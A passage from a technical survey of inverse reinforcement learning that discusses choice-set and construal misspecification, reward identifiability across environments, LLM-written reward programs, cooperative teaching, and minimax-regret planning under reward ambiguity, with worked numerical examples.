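A learner can even infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the ladder blocks every route that avoids the rug, and someone who hates walking on the rug takes the route that crosses the least of it. If the learner thinks the routes that avoid the rug were open, it will conclude that the person likes the rug.

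Freedman and colleagues measured these effects in four simulated grids containing lava. They drew the person's real choice set and the robot's assumed one at random from the demonstrations that would be optimal under some reward. In the typical case, the robot's wrong assumption did not affect its performance. The damage was greatest when the person lacked the best option and the two sets only partly overlapped, with an average loss of 2.06 and a worst loss of 24.7. When the robot's set included all of the person's options plus the best one, which the person lacked, the average loss was 0.23. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, because a robot that assumes many alternatives is less likely to see the person's choice as the worst one available.

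Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, someone steering a robot arm with a joystick can't keep a coffee cup upright, and their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes that the person could have made any movement, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when a person always picks their best available option, a robot that overestimates the person's choice set can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it at worst learns nothing.

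Waiting for the person to show what else they could do takes too long, because someone trying to teach well avoids their worse options. Suppose they can tilt the cup or turn it over, and tilting it is worth 1 more. With $\beta = 5$, there is at most a 29 per cent chance that they turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate alternatives that the person could almost certainly have produced, by adding small errors to the demonstration, leaving out some joystick movements or holding the joystick steadier. The real demonstration spills less than most of these, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup upright. In a 2020 study with ten students and three tasks, this method gave more accurate rewards than Bayesian IRL with all possible alternatives.

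The two papers' results on confidence also differ. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, robots with too small a choice set tended to be overconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that such robots are overcautious. Their proof assumes that the person makes no mistakes, so adding an alternative to the choice set can only eliminate hypotheses. Under the Boltzmann model used in the simulations, an added alternative can make the leading hypothesis less probable without eliminating it, which makes the robot less certain.

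Freedman and colleagues' most realistic example gives some support for assuming a small choice set. The person in the example considers only paths that end at the goal, although a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal would be better. The robot assumes a larger choice set and learns a badly wrong reward. Assuming too small a choice set seems the safer mistake for a robot that can act cautiously while several hypotheses remain. For a robot that has to settle on one reward function, learning nothing is also dangerous, because it could still choose the hypothesis that any behavior is acceptable.

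### When the person divides up the world differently

Suppose the gap between a table and a chair is just wide enough to walk through. The learner's map shows the gap, but the person thinks of the table and chair as one obstacle and walks around both. The learner may infer that the person dislikes narrow spaces, or enjoys the longer walk.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, call such a simplified view of a task a construal. They represent it as a set of transition probabilities $\tilde T$ that the person plans with, which may differ from the real ones, $T$. In the mug-carrier's $\tilde T$, a step into the gap leads nowhere. The learner then infers the reward and the construal together from the demonstrations $\zeta$:

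$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \;\propto\; P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T)$$

They also bound how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring construals. The bound is the largest reward times $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest difference between $T$ and $\tilde T$ for any action. For a discount factor of 0.9, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 90. If the person thinks a passable gap is solid, the difference is 2, the largest possible, and the bound is 180 times the largest reward. But the returns of two policies can never differ by more than 20 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when the person's view is nearly accurate.

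Their simulations are more informative. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. In two of three simulated towns, she can reach the bakery only by cutting through unlocked buildings. She assumes that all buildings are closed, so she goes to the restaurant in those two towns and to the bakery in the third. A standard learner assumes she knows which buildings are unlocked, and becomes confident that she prefers the restaurant. A learner that also considers that she may think they are all closed correctly infers that she prefers the bakery, because she went there the one time she thought she could.

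The researchers then showed 100 people the same paths on abstract grids, with coloured squares for the two destinations. In this difficult case, 70 per cent correctly inferred which destination the walker preferred, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in three easier cases. People's average answers matched the joint model more closely than the standard one (correlations of 0.97 and 0.76), but each correlation is based on only four cases. The researchers had told participants that walkers might overlook the shortcuts, so the experiment shows that people can use this explanation when someone suggests it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

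The joint model had a similar advantage, because the researchers gave it two construals to choose from. A learner that allows every possible construal has the same problem as one that allows every possible planner, because the mug-carrier's trips would fit even the zero reward if the carrier believed that only three routes existed. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings contain far more features than their grids and that a simple hard-coded list of construals would not be enough.

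### Letting a language model write the reward

The methods described so far need either a designer to choose the features or a network to find them in raw data. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write the whole reward function as a short, human-readable Python program. The program can define its own concepts, such as "the cell in front of the agent".

The search starts with expert demonstrations and some behaviour by an agent acting at random. The language model looks at a sample and writes several candidate programs. Each candidate $r$ gets a score for how well it separates the two groups:

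$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D_r(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}\big[\log\big(1 - D_r(s)\big)\big]$$

$D_r(s)$ converts the reward into an estimated probability that the state came from an expert. A constant reward scores badly because it can't separate expert states from negative examples. The algorithm then samples a candidate, with better ones more likely to be chosen, and shows the language model the candidate's code and states that the candidate scored wrongly. The model writes a revised version, the algorithm keeps the best programs, and the cycle repeats for up to 100 generations. If necessary, the algorithm trains an agent on the best reward and adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples for another round.

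In the mug-carrier example, an agent moving at random rarely reaches the desk, so a program that only checks whether the mug has arrived can separate the person's trips from the random ones. But an agent trained on that program will sometimes walk across the rug. Once that agent's trips are added as negative examples, then to keep a high score the program must also check whether the rug was crossed. This step can also make the reward too narrow, because it counts the agent's trips as negative even when the person would have been happy with them.

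Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of simulated rooms with doors, keys and coloured objects. With eight expert demonstrations per task, the learned programs ranked every expert state in the test data above every negative one. The researchers then trained agents on these rewards and compared them with agents trained with GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that received 2,000 demonstrations per task. On a task that involved opening two doors, the GRACE agents succeeded every time and the GAIL agents 37 per cent of the time. When one reward covered many tasks, the GRACE agents succeeded 92 per cent of the time, the GAIL agents 31 per cent, and agents trained on the true reward 95 per cent.

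BabyAI's code may have been in the language model's training data, so the researchers added three new tasks. GRACE's agents succeeded on 0, 9 and 35 per cent of attempts at these. Agents trained on the true reward did no better on the first two tasks but reached 79 per cent on the third, so GRACE's reward may not explain the low scores on the first two. GRACE also did well at controlling simulated walking robots, except for the humanoid, whose state contains a long list of numbers that was probably hard for the language model to interpret.

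Some of the programs were overly broad. For the two-door task, GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored which door the agent opened first. For a task that involved moving two balls into different rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. One reason may be that only the last state of each expert demonstration counted as a positive example, and two doors opened in either order look the same at the end. The researchers report that a relevant negative example easily fixes such errors, but someone has to notice the error to know which example to provide.

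Readable code makes errors easier to notice. GRACE's reward function for setting a phone timer gives the full reward once the right digits are on the screen, and according to a comment in the code, the timer need not be running. A user who wants an alarm in six hours can see that this is too broad. But a reader has to know what to look for. A program for the mug task might have one line for the desk and one for the rug, and only someone already thinking of the laptop would notice that it had no line for the laptop.

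Reward code is also hard to interpret when the quantities it uses have no clear meaning. For example, the reward for a simulated hopping robot gives a bonus when "feature 0" and "feature 1" are negative, because they usually were in the expert's data. The rule is easy to read, but a reader can't tell from it why negative values are good or whether they would still be good for a different robot.

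## Demonstrations from several environments

All twelve routes across the mug-carrier's room are equally easy, so the person gives up nothing by avoiding the laptop. Suppose that in another room, the short way to the desk takes eight steps and passes close to the laptop, and the only way around takes twelve. With a reward of 10 for arriving and a discount factor of 0.9, the short way is worth 4.78 and the detour 3.14, before any penalties. If the person acts optimally and takes the detour, the penalty for passing the laptop must lower the short way's value by at least 1.64. If they act optimally and take the short way, the penalty lowers its value by at most 1.64.

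Either choice gives the learner information that no number of trips in the first room could. Without mistakes, someone rewarded only for reaching the desk would take the short way, so a detour contradicts that hypothesis. The possibility of mistakes weakens this evidence only a little. Under Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, someone who cares only about the desk takes the detour 16 per cent of the time, and someone who loses 5 units of reward by passing the laptop takes it 97 per cent of the time. Three detours then favour the second hypothesis by about 210 to 1. Habit is also a less likely explanation, because the person has no old route to repeat in a new room.

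The zero reward still fits if we assume only perfect optimality, and no number of rooms will exclude it without a further assumption.

### Why a reward learned in one room can fail in the next

Often a robot has to use its reward in an environment where nobody has demonstrated anything. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can go as badly as possible. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the transition probabilities of the old and new environments, $R_1$ the true reward, and $L(s,a)$ any function at all. Then some reward $R_2$ differs from $R_1$ only by $S'$-redistribution in the old environment, and yet

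$$\sum_{s'} \tau_2(s' \mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s') = L(s,a)$$

for every state and action where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ differ. The old demonstrations fit $R_2$ exactly as well as $R_1$, so they put no limit on what the learned reward recommends wherever the probabilities have changed.

In the earlier example of the chair, the person spills something one time in ten, so rewards of −10 for a spill and 0 for getting past safely average −1. If someone moves the chair and the risk rises to two in ten, squeezing past should be worth −2. But rewards of 98 for a spill and −12 for getting past safely also average −1 before the move, and they average 10 after it. A robot with these rewards would seek out the chair. We could choose the two rewards to give any other average after the move while keeping the first at −1, because two linear equations in two unknowns always have a solution when the probabilities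 differ.

A smaller change in the environment requires more extreme rewards. If the risk rose to only 11 in 100, the two rewards would have to be 989 and −111 to give the same average of 10. A preference for small rewards therefore gives a learner some protection that the demonstrations don't.

The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. If a reward depends only on the state and the action, it cannot be redistributed between a spill and a safe passage. But potential shaping is then no longer harmless in every environment, as it is when the reward depends on the next state.

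In the walk from the door through the hall to the desk, suppose the reward is 1 for arriving and the potential is 5 in the hall. To write the shaped reward without the next state, the learner must average the shaping term over the outcomes in the building where it learned. A step towards the hall then earns $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, wherever the robot ends up. In a second building, the hall is blocked, so a step towards it leaves the robot at the door, and another route to the desk takes three steps. That route has a discounted return of 0.81, while walking into the obstacle forever earns 4.5 per step, for a discounted total of 45. If the reward depended on the next state, a step that ended back at the door would earn nothing.

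### When two environments are enough

The blocked hall also lets the learner rule out the shaped reward. Someone with that reward would keep walking into the obstacle, so the learner can reject it as soon as the person walks around.

Cao and colleagues generalise this for people who value some randomness in their own behaviour. In one environment, every reward function that fits such a person's policy $\pi$ has the form

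$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[v(s')\big]$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much the person values randomness, $T$ contains the transition probabilities, and $v$ can assign any value to each state. A second environment, or a second discount factor, gives another expression for the same $f$, with its own unknown values $\tilde v$. Setting the two equal gives one equation for each combination of state and action. In a room with 100 positions and four actions, that makes 400 equations for 200 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which doesn't affect behaviour in the unending tasks that the theorem covers.

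*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. The learner can't identify the reward if there are potentials $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, neither of them constant, with

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\Phi(s')\big] - \Phi(s) = \tilde\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde T}\big[\Psi(s')\big] - \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, where the tilde marks the second environment. The same change to the reward then counts as shaping in both places, so nobody's behaviour reveals it.

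We can use this condition to work out how different the second room has to be. Suppose it has the same discount factor as the first room and differs only in the result of one action at one position. Any potential whose average over the old results of that action equals its average over the new results still satisfies the condition. The second room therefore removes at most one of the 100 free values, and the learner needs at least 99 such changes to remove all but the constant. Moving one chair is not enough unless the chair affects the only decision the robot will face.

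Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a way to calculate whether the condition holds. They put the coefficients of the equations into a table, with 400 rows and 200 columns in our example, and showed that two environments identify the reward if and only if the rank of the table is one less than its number of columns. In their simulations, all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments passed this test. Two versions of a 100-position grid also passed. They differed only in how often the agent moved to a random neighbouring position, 40 per cent of the time in one and 20 per cent in the other, but this small difference was enough because it affects every step.

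Passing the test guarantees less when the learner has to estimate the behaviour and the transition probabilities from data. Cao and colleagues point out that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a safety margin that grows with the error in the transition probabilities.

Some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many environments the demonstrations come from. Suppose the state records whether the sun is shining. The person can't influence the weather, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether they enjoy sunshine for its own sake. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when the state contains a variable the person can't influence, even if that variable's probabilities differ between environments.

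But a robot may not need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues also prove that demonstrations from two environments are enough for planning in a third if demonstrations from the third would not narrow down the possible rewards any further. They tested this in a grid where wind pushed the agent. Demonstrations from four experts facing different winds did not determine the full reward, but the recovered reward still produced the right behaviour under a new wind distribution.

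Knowing the relevant features also helps identify the reward. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the general table had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799, because the firm couldn't control shocks to its productivity. With three known features (sales, remaining capital and new investment), two environments determined their weights exactly.

A learner with demonstrations from only one environment can make a stronger assumption instead. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool the behaviour of many people with different rewards, such as commuters on one transport network, to predict how each would respond to a change such as a closed train line. Pooling helps because one commuter's trips can fill gaps in another's, if a few common patterns explain everyone's choices. It doesn't remove the ambiguity from shaping. To do that,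 Tran and colleagues assume that the average reward in each state is known for some fixed mix of actions. One could assume, for example, that standing still is always worth zero. This would rule out the shaped reward from the hall, because standing still there earns $0.9 \times 5 - 5 = -0.5$. If the assumption is wrong, however, the learner gets a unique but incorrect reward.

### Demonstrating only after a mistake

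These identifiability theorems rely on people varying their behaviour, so that the frequencies of their choices carry information. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh instead consider perfectly optimal demonstrators. They split the person's reward into a known part $R$, which is specific to the task, and an unknown part $\theta^*$, which the person brings to every task. For the mug-carrier, $R$ rewards reaching the desk, and $\theta^*$ contains their attitudes to rugs and laptops. This split makes the zero hypothesis testable. If $\theta^*$ is zero, the person should take the best route for the known task, so a detour that earns less under $R$ shows that $\theta^*$ is not zero.

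A learner that can choose the tasks can find $\theta^*$ quickly. Suppose it lets the person either stay beside the laptop or leave for a neutral corner, and adds a known bonus for staying. If the person leaves despite a bonus of 0.5, being near the laptop is worth −0.5 or less to them. The learner then tries a bonus of 0.75 and continues this way, halving the range of possible values each time. It can do this for every position at once if each demonstration shows what the person does from every starting point. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many positions there are.

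Real learners usually can't change their environment this freely, so Amin and colleagues also study tasks that arrive in any order, including the worst possible order. For each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy's return is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best possible return, the person does nothing. Otherwise, they object and demonstrate what they wanted.

The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the values of $\theta^*$ it still considers possible, and it acts as if the centre were correct. At the start, the centre is zero, so the agent behaves as though the person had no preferences beyond the task. This is the broadest hypothesis available. When the person objects, the agent knows that the true $\theta^*$ favours the demonstration over its own proposal by more than the centre does. This rules out the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side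 of the centre, and the agent fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With $d$ unknown numbers in $\theta^*$, the agent can make at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes, even over an unlimited number of tasks. If the only unknowns are the weights on the rug and the laptop, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the limit is 48. If each of 99 positions has its own unknown reward, it is about 118,000. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to $d \ln(1/\epsilon)$ in the worst case.

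The objections provide the negative examples that ordinary demonstrations lack, but they come only when a broad hypothesis leads to unwanted behaviour. Until then, the agent can keep the hypothesis. If it works only in the original room, it can keep copying the first demonstration without learning anything about the laptop, and it may make its next mistake years later, when someone rearranges the furniture.

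The bound also counts every mistake larger than $\epsilon$ equally, whether it is a slightly slow walk or a ruined laptop. This matters less if the person checks the plan before the robot carries it out, but then they have to notice what is wrong with it.

When the agent acts first and the person sees only a single walk, Amin and colleagues ask the person to demonstrate from the exact place where the agent went wrong, because a demonstration from the door might never reach that place. The learner must also average over batches of mistakes to reduce the effect of chance, which makes the guaranteed limit much larger, in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$.

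### Choosing the next environment

A designer who can change the environment, but can't add arbitrary reward bonuses to it, may still choose which environment to use for the next demonstration. Robotics laboratories can often move an object or change its weight easily, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the first guarantees for a learner that picks environments from a fixed list.

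Their method measures how much an environment $P$ reveals by a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$, which records how strongly the person's behaviour there would respond to a change in each weight of the reward. Adding these matrices over all the demonstrations so far gives $\mathcal{H}_k$, the information already collected. The value of another demonstration in $P$ is

$$g_k(P) = \big\|\,\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal{H}_P\,\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\,\big\|$$

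which is the largest ratio of new to old information for any combination of weights. (If demonstrations from the list can never reveal some combination, the calculation leaves it out.) Suppose the learner has 10 units of information about the rug and 0.5 about the laptop. One room offers 1 more unit about the rug, so its score is $1/10 = 0.1$. Another offers only 0.4, but about the laptop, and scores $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. The learner should choose the second room, although it provides less information in total.

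The same number limits how badly the learned reward can perform in $P$. If an environment would teach the learner a lot, behaviour there depends on weights that the learner barely knows, so a robot working there now would probably behave badly.

Since $\mathcal{H}_P$ depends on the unknown reward, the learner first visits every environment in turn as a warm-up. Once it has a reasonable estimate, it always picks the environment with the highest score. Villin and colleagues prove that the worst shortfall across the list then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Apart from the warm-up, the bound doesn't depend on the length of the list, so adding redundant rooms doesn't weaken it. In a room outside the list, part of the error may never disappear. For example, if no listed room makes the person choose between a detour and the laptop, more demonstrations in those rooms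 won't show which they would choose.

The experiments tested the method on simulated experts. In one, the learner could choose among 100 mazes, from nearly empty ones to ones with no route to any goal. Without a warm-up, active choice did as well after 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did after 100. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the guarantee doesn't cover the version without a warm-up. The version with a warm-up, which took up a third of the demonstrations, needed about 60 to catch up.

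The learner often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. There, the expert wandered evenly over all the open squares, which showed that no square was better than another. Similarly, in the mug-carrier's room, one could block the way to the desk and see whether the person still avoids the rug. These inferences work only because the learner knows how much randomness to expect. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether the expert had no preference or was just bad at acting on one.

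In another experiment, the learner collected 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, and the researchers tested its reward in 1,000 new ones. When the listed environments differed to varying degrees, the worst shortfall was 0.126 for active choice without a warm-up, 0.136 with one, and 0.196 for taking the environments in turn. When they were all about equally different, active choice barely helped (0.029 against 0.032). The learned reward carried over better than behavioural cloning only after the learner had seen several environments. With all the demonstrations from a single environment, it did worse in both cases (0.244 against 0.200 in the first and 0.182 against 0.151 in the second).

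### Demonstrations chosen to teach

So far, the person has acted as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants a robot to learn might act differently, for example by walking around the laptop in an exaggerated curve. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a two-player game. Only the person knows the reward function, but both players receive the person's reward. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so teaching and learning don't have to be added as separate goals.

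In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, takes the middle of that range and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards.

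If the robot has a model of this reasoning, it should interpret the demonstration differently too. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and the robot interprets that choice accordingly. Without the robot, the person would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour. A learner that treats an exaggerated curve as expert behaviour may wrongly infer that the person likes long walks.

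In grid simulations from 2016, an expert demonstrator went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who was teaching also visited a second good place. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that learned from teaching demonstrations performed significantly better than those that learned from expert ones. They did best when they assumed a moderate amount of error from the person. A robot that assumes perfect behaviour treats too many reward functions as consistent with the same path, and one that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from any path.

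Finding the best joint strategy takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces that computation by an exponential factor and drops the requirement that the person be rational. The strategy also assumes that the two players agree in advance on what each demonstration will mean, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for people. Amin and colleagues add that the game takes place in a single environment, so even a perfect teacher cannot show which reward is correct if no behaviour in that environment could distinguish the candidates.

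Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, let the teacher choose environments as well. Their teacher can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct the robot's trajectory or press an emergency stop. For a perfectly reliable teacher, each of these amounts to one or more statements that one trajectory is at least as good as another:

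$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\big) \ge 0$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, and $\Phi$ gives the discounted feature totals of the better trajectory $\xi^+$ and the worse one $\xi^-$. For example, if the person stops the robot at the edge of the rug, standing still there must be at least as good as continuing. The method lists every such inequality that the available environments could produce. It repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most new inequalities until it has covered them all, and then chooses individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

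Larian and colleagues tested this with 50 simulated grids, ten of which they kept for the final test. For every type of feedback, rewards learned from the chosen feedback led to optimal behaviour in those ten grids. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left substantial errors. When teaching by demonstration, the method also used fewer environments, an average of 4.3 instead of 5.2.

These results show how much well-chosen feedback can teach, but the teacher must already know the true weights, and a person who could write them down would not need to teach them. The zero reward also satisfies all the inequalities, so the learner still needed a maximum-margin rule to avoid it.

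### When another kind of feedback helps

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity if each distinguishes some reward functions that the other doesn't. If one source already distinguishes all the reward functions that the other does, adding the other doesn't help when data are unlimited.

Comparisons between whole walks pass this test where it matters for transfer. Demonstrations reveal only the average reward for squeezing past the chair, but asking the person whether they prefer a walk with a spill or one without gives information about the spill itself. With unlimited comparisons and Boltzmann-style errors, the learner could reject the reward of 98 for spilling coffee. Some ambiguity would remain, from shaping and from transitions that can't occur in the old room. The reward would still carry over to a room with different risks, provided that the discount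 factor stays the same and the new room allows no transitions that were impossible in the old one. The comparisons would not have been needed for planning within the old room.

The learner works out how much worse a spill is from how often people give the wrong answer, so it needs many answers to the same question and a correct model of their mistakes. If people never made mistakes, the learner could work out only how they rank the walks, which isn't enough to weigh a small risk of a spill against a long detour.

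Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward weights more than five comparisons, corrections or emergency stops, because each demonstration implies that many alternatives were no better. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed them down most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones that nobody would demonstrate.

### What must stay the same across environments

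Combining environments makes sense only if the person has the same reward in each. Someone may avoid stepping on an expensive rug at home but walk across the carpet at work. A learner whose only feature is "on a rug" would treat these as conflicting evidence about one weight. With features for the rug's price and owner, a single reward could explain both, but the learner needs those features in advance. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their guarantees would not hold if the sleeping cat were not among those features.

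The data can sometimes expose a false assumption. In the example with 400 equations and 200 unknowns, if the person's reward changed between the rooms, the equations would usually have no solution. Cao and colleagues allow for this in their theorem, concluding that a consistent reward either is unique up to a constant or doesn't exist. The lack of a solution doesn't show whether the reward changed, the behaviour model was wrong or the learner misjudged where actions lead. With only a few demonstrations, the inconsistency may also look like noise.

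The learner also has to know how the person turns rewards into behaviour. Villin and colleagues assume that it knows how random the expert's choices are, and show that if the expert departs from the assumed model, the added error is proportional to the reward the expert loses by doing so. The error is therefore small when the person is nearly optimal. This result doesn't help if the person's rationality is completely unknown, because someone who reliably fails to get what they want would behave, in every environment, like someone who wants the opposite and gets it.

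## Acting while several rewards still fit

A robot often has to act before it has enough data to identify a single reward. Suppose it has seen four of the mug-carrier's trips, all of which stayed off the rug and one of which passed the laptop. The specification score from earlier gives "off the rug" a probability of 62 per cent and "off the rug and clear of the laptop" 35 per cent, with the small remainder on "anything goes". The robot now has to work in the second room, which has no rug. The short way to the desk passes the laptop, and the detour takes four more steps. If the person minds about the laptop, passing it lowers the return by 5.

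| Choice | Return if the laptop doesn't matter | Return if it does | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short way | 4.78 | −0.22 | 3.03 |
| Detour | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Ask, then choose | 4.78 | 3.14 | 4.21, minus the cost of asking |

A robot that acts on the most probable hypothesis takes the short way, with a 35 per cent chance of doing something the person minds. A robot that maximises expected reward takes the detour by a small margin, but would take the short way if the probability that the laptop matters fell below 33 per cent. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour whatever the probabilities. Asking gains about 1.1 over the detour, so it is worthwhile if the interruption is a smaller loss to the person than that and the robot can trust the answer.

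### Planning for the worst remaining reward

The simplest worst-case rule picks the plan whose lowest possible return is highest. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, a 2020 paper on agents that don't know exactly how their environment works, says such plans are often too conservative. When the rewards are unknown, an overly broad hypothesis can cause the same problem. If the zero reward is still in the set, no plan can guarantee a return above zero. The detour's guarantee falls from 3.14 to 0, and standing at the door forever becomes just as good under this rule.

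Minimax regret avoids this problem by picking the plan whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best plan under the same reward, is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the rule to a feasible set $\mathcal{R}$. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, the rule chooses

$$\arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\ \Big(\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)\Big)$$

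Under the zero reward, every plan has zero regret, so that hypothesis no longer affects the choice. The robot takes the detour because its largest regret is 1.64, when the laptop doesn't matter, compared with 3.36 for the short way, when the laptop does matter. If the penalty for passing the laptop were only 2 instead of 5, the short way's largest regret would be 0.36 and the robot would take it. Under the first rule, the robot would still take the detour, to avoid a return of 2.78.

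*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) gives another argument for regret. Suppose an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, success is clearly better than failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Minimax regret then always selects such a policy. The first rule may not, because it compares policies only by their worst outcome, and failure may be unavoidable in some environments.

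If the robot may choose at random, it can lower its largest average regret from 1.64 to 1.10 by taking the short way on a third of its trips. Someone who cares about the laptop would not consider this cautious, so a designer who wants to prevent individual accidents has to rule out choosing routes at random.

Minimax regret may add nothing over copying the demonstrator in the environment where the demonstrations took place. If the demonstrator is optimal under every reward in the feasible set, copying them has zero regret under all of those rewards. Minimax regret becomes useful when the environment changes, the demonstrator is imperfect, or someone wants to use the reward for another purpose.

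### Measuring the damage that ambiguity can do

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend worst-case choice to any use of a reward. They describe the use by a loss $\mathcal{L}(R, x)$, which says how bad the choice $x$ would be if $R$ were the true reward. For planning, $x$ is a policy and the loss is its regret. The best guarantee anyone can give is

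$$\mathcal{I} = \min_{x}\ \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathcal{L}(R, x)$$

They call $\mathcal{I}$ the uninformativeness of the data for that use. The test that Skalse and colleagues proposed shows only whether the ambiguity is harmless, whereas $\mathcal{I}$ also measures how much harm it could do. The uninformativeness of the same trips may be zero for planning in the old room and large for planning in the new room. Lazzati and Metelli point out that algorithms that pick one reward from the feasible set usually don't estimate the possible loss.

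The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward. It accepts demonstrations from people who fall short of the best return by a known amount, as well as comparisons between trajectories or between policies. It first uses recordings to estimate how often each policy visits each state and takes each action, and it explores the demonstrators' environments to learn where actions lead. It then searches the feasible set for the rewards that give the first policy its largest advantage over the second, $M$, and its smallest, $m$. Its estimate is the midpoint, $(M+m)/2$, and the largest possible error is half the difference between $M$ and $m$, $(M-m)/2$.

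For the short way and the detour, $M$ is 1.64 and $m$ is −3.36. The midpoint of −0.86 suggests that the detour is better, but the data don't settle the matter because the possible error of 2.5 is larger than 0.86.

Each search is a convex problem. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the reward a little, then the penalty for conflicting with the data. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data and enough steps, the true error will with high probability exceed the certified one by at most a chosen tolerance. The data required grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. The proof requires at least one reward that satisfies every constraint with room to spare. This excludes demonstrators whom the learner assumes to be perfectly optimal, because they would have to do better than optimal to leave any room.

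They illustrated the method with a three-lane road on which a driver, Alice, passes balls, squares and triangles. Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task was to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer was 0.39. One demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories left a range from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL answered with the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by twice as much. Because the range includes zero, the six pieces of data didn't show which way of driving Alice prefers. The researchers gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities, so this experiment didn't test how well it works with limited data.

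The same framework can select a reward function instead of a policy or a number. The safest choice is the reward that minimizes the greatest distance to any feasible reward. Lazzati and Metelli show that this choice is not always feasible itself. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* takes a less pessimistic approach by using the average of the feasible set, for which it derives exact formulas.

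### Training against rewards chosen to embarrass the policy

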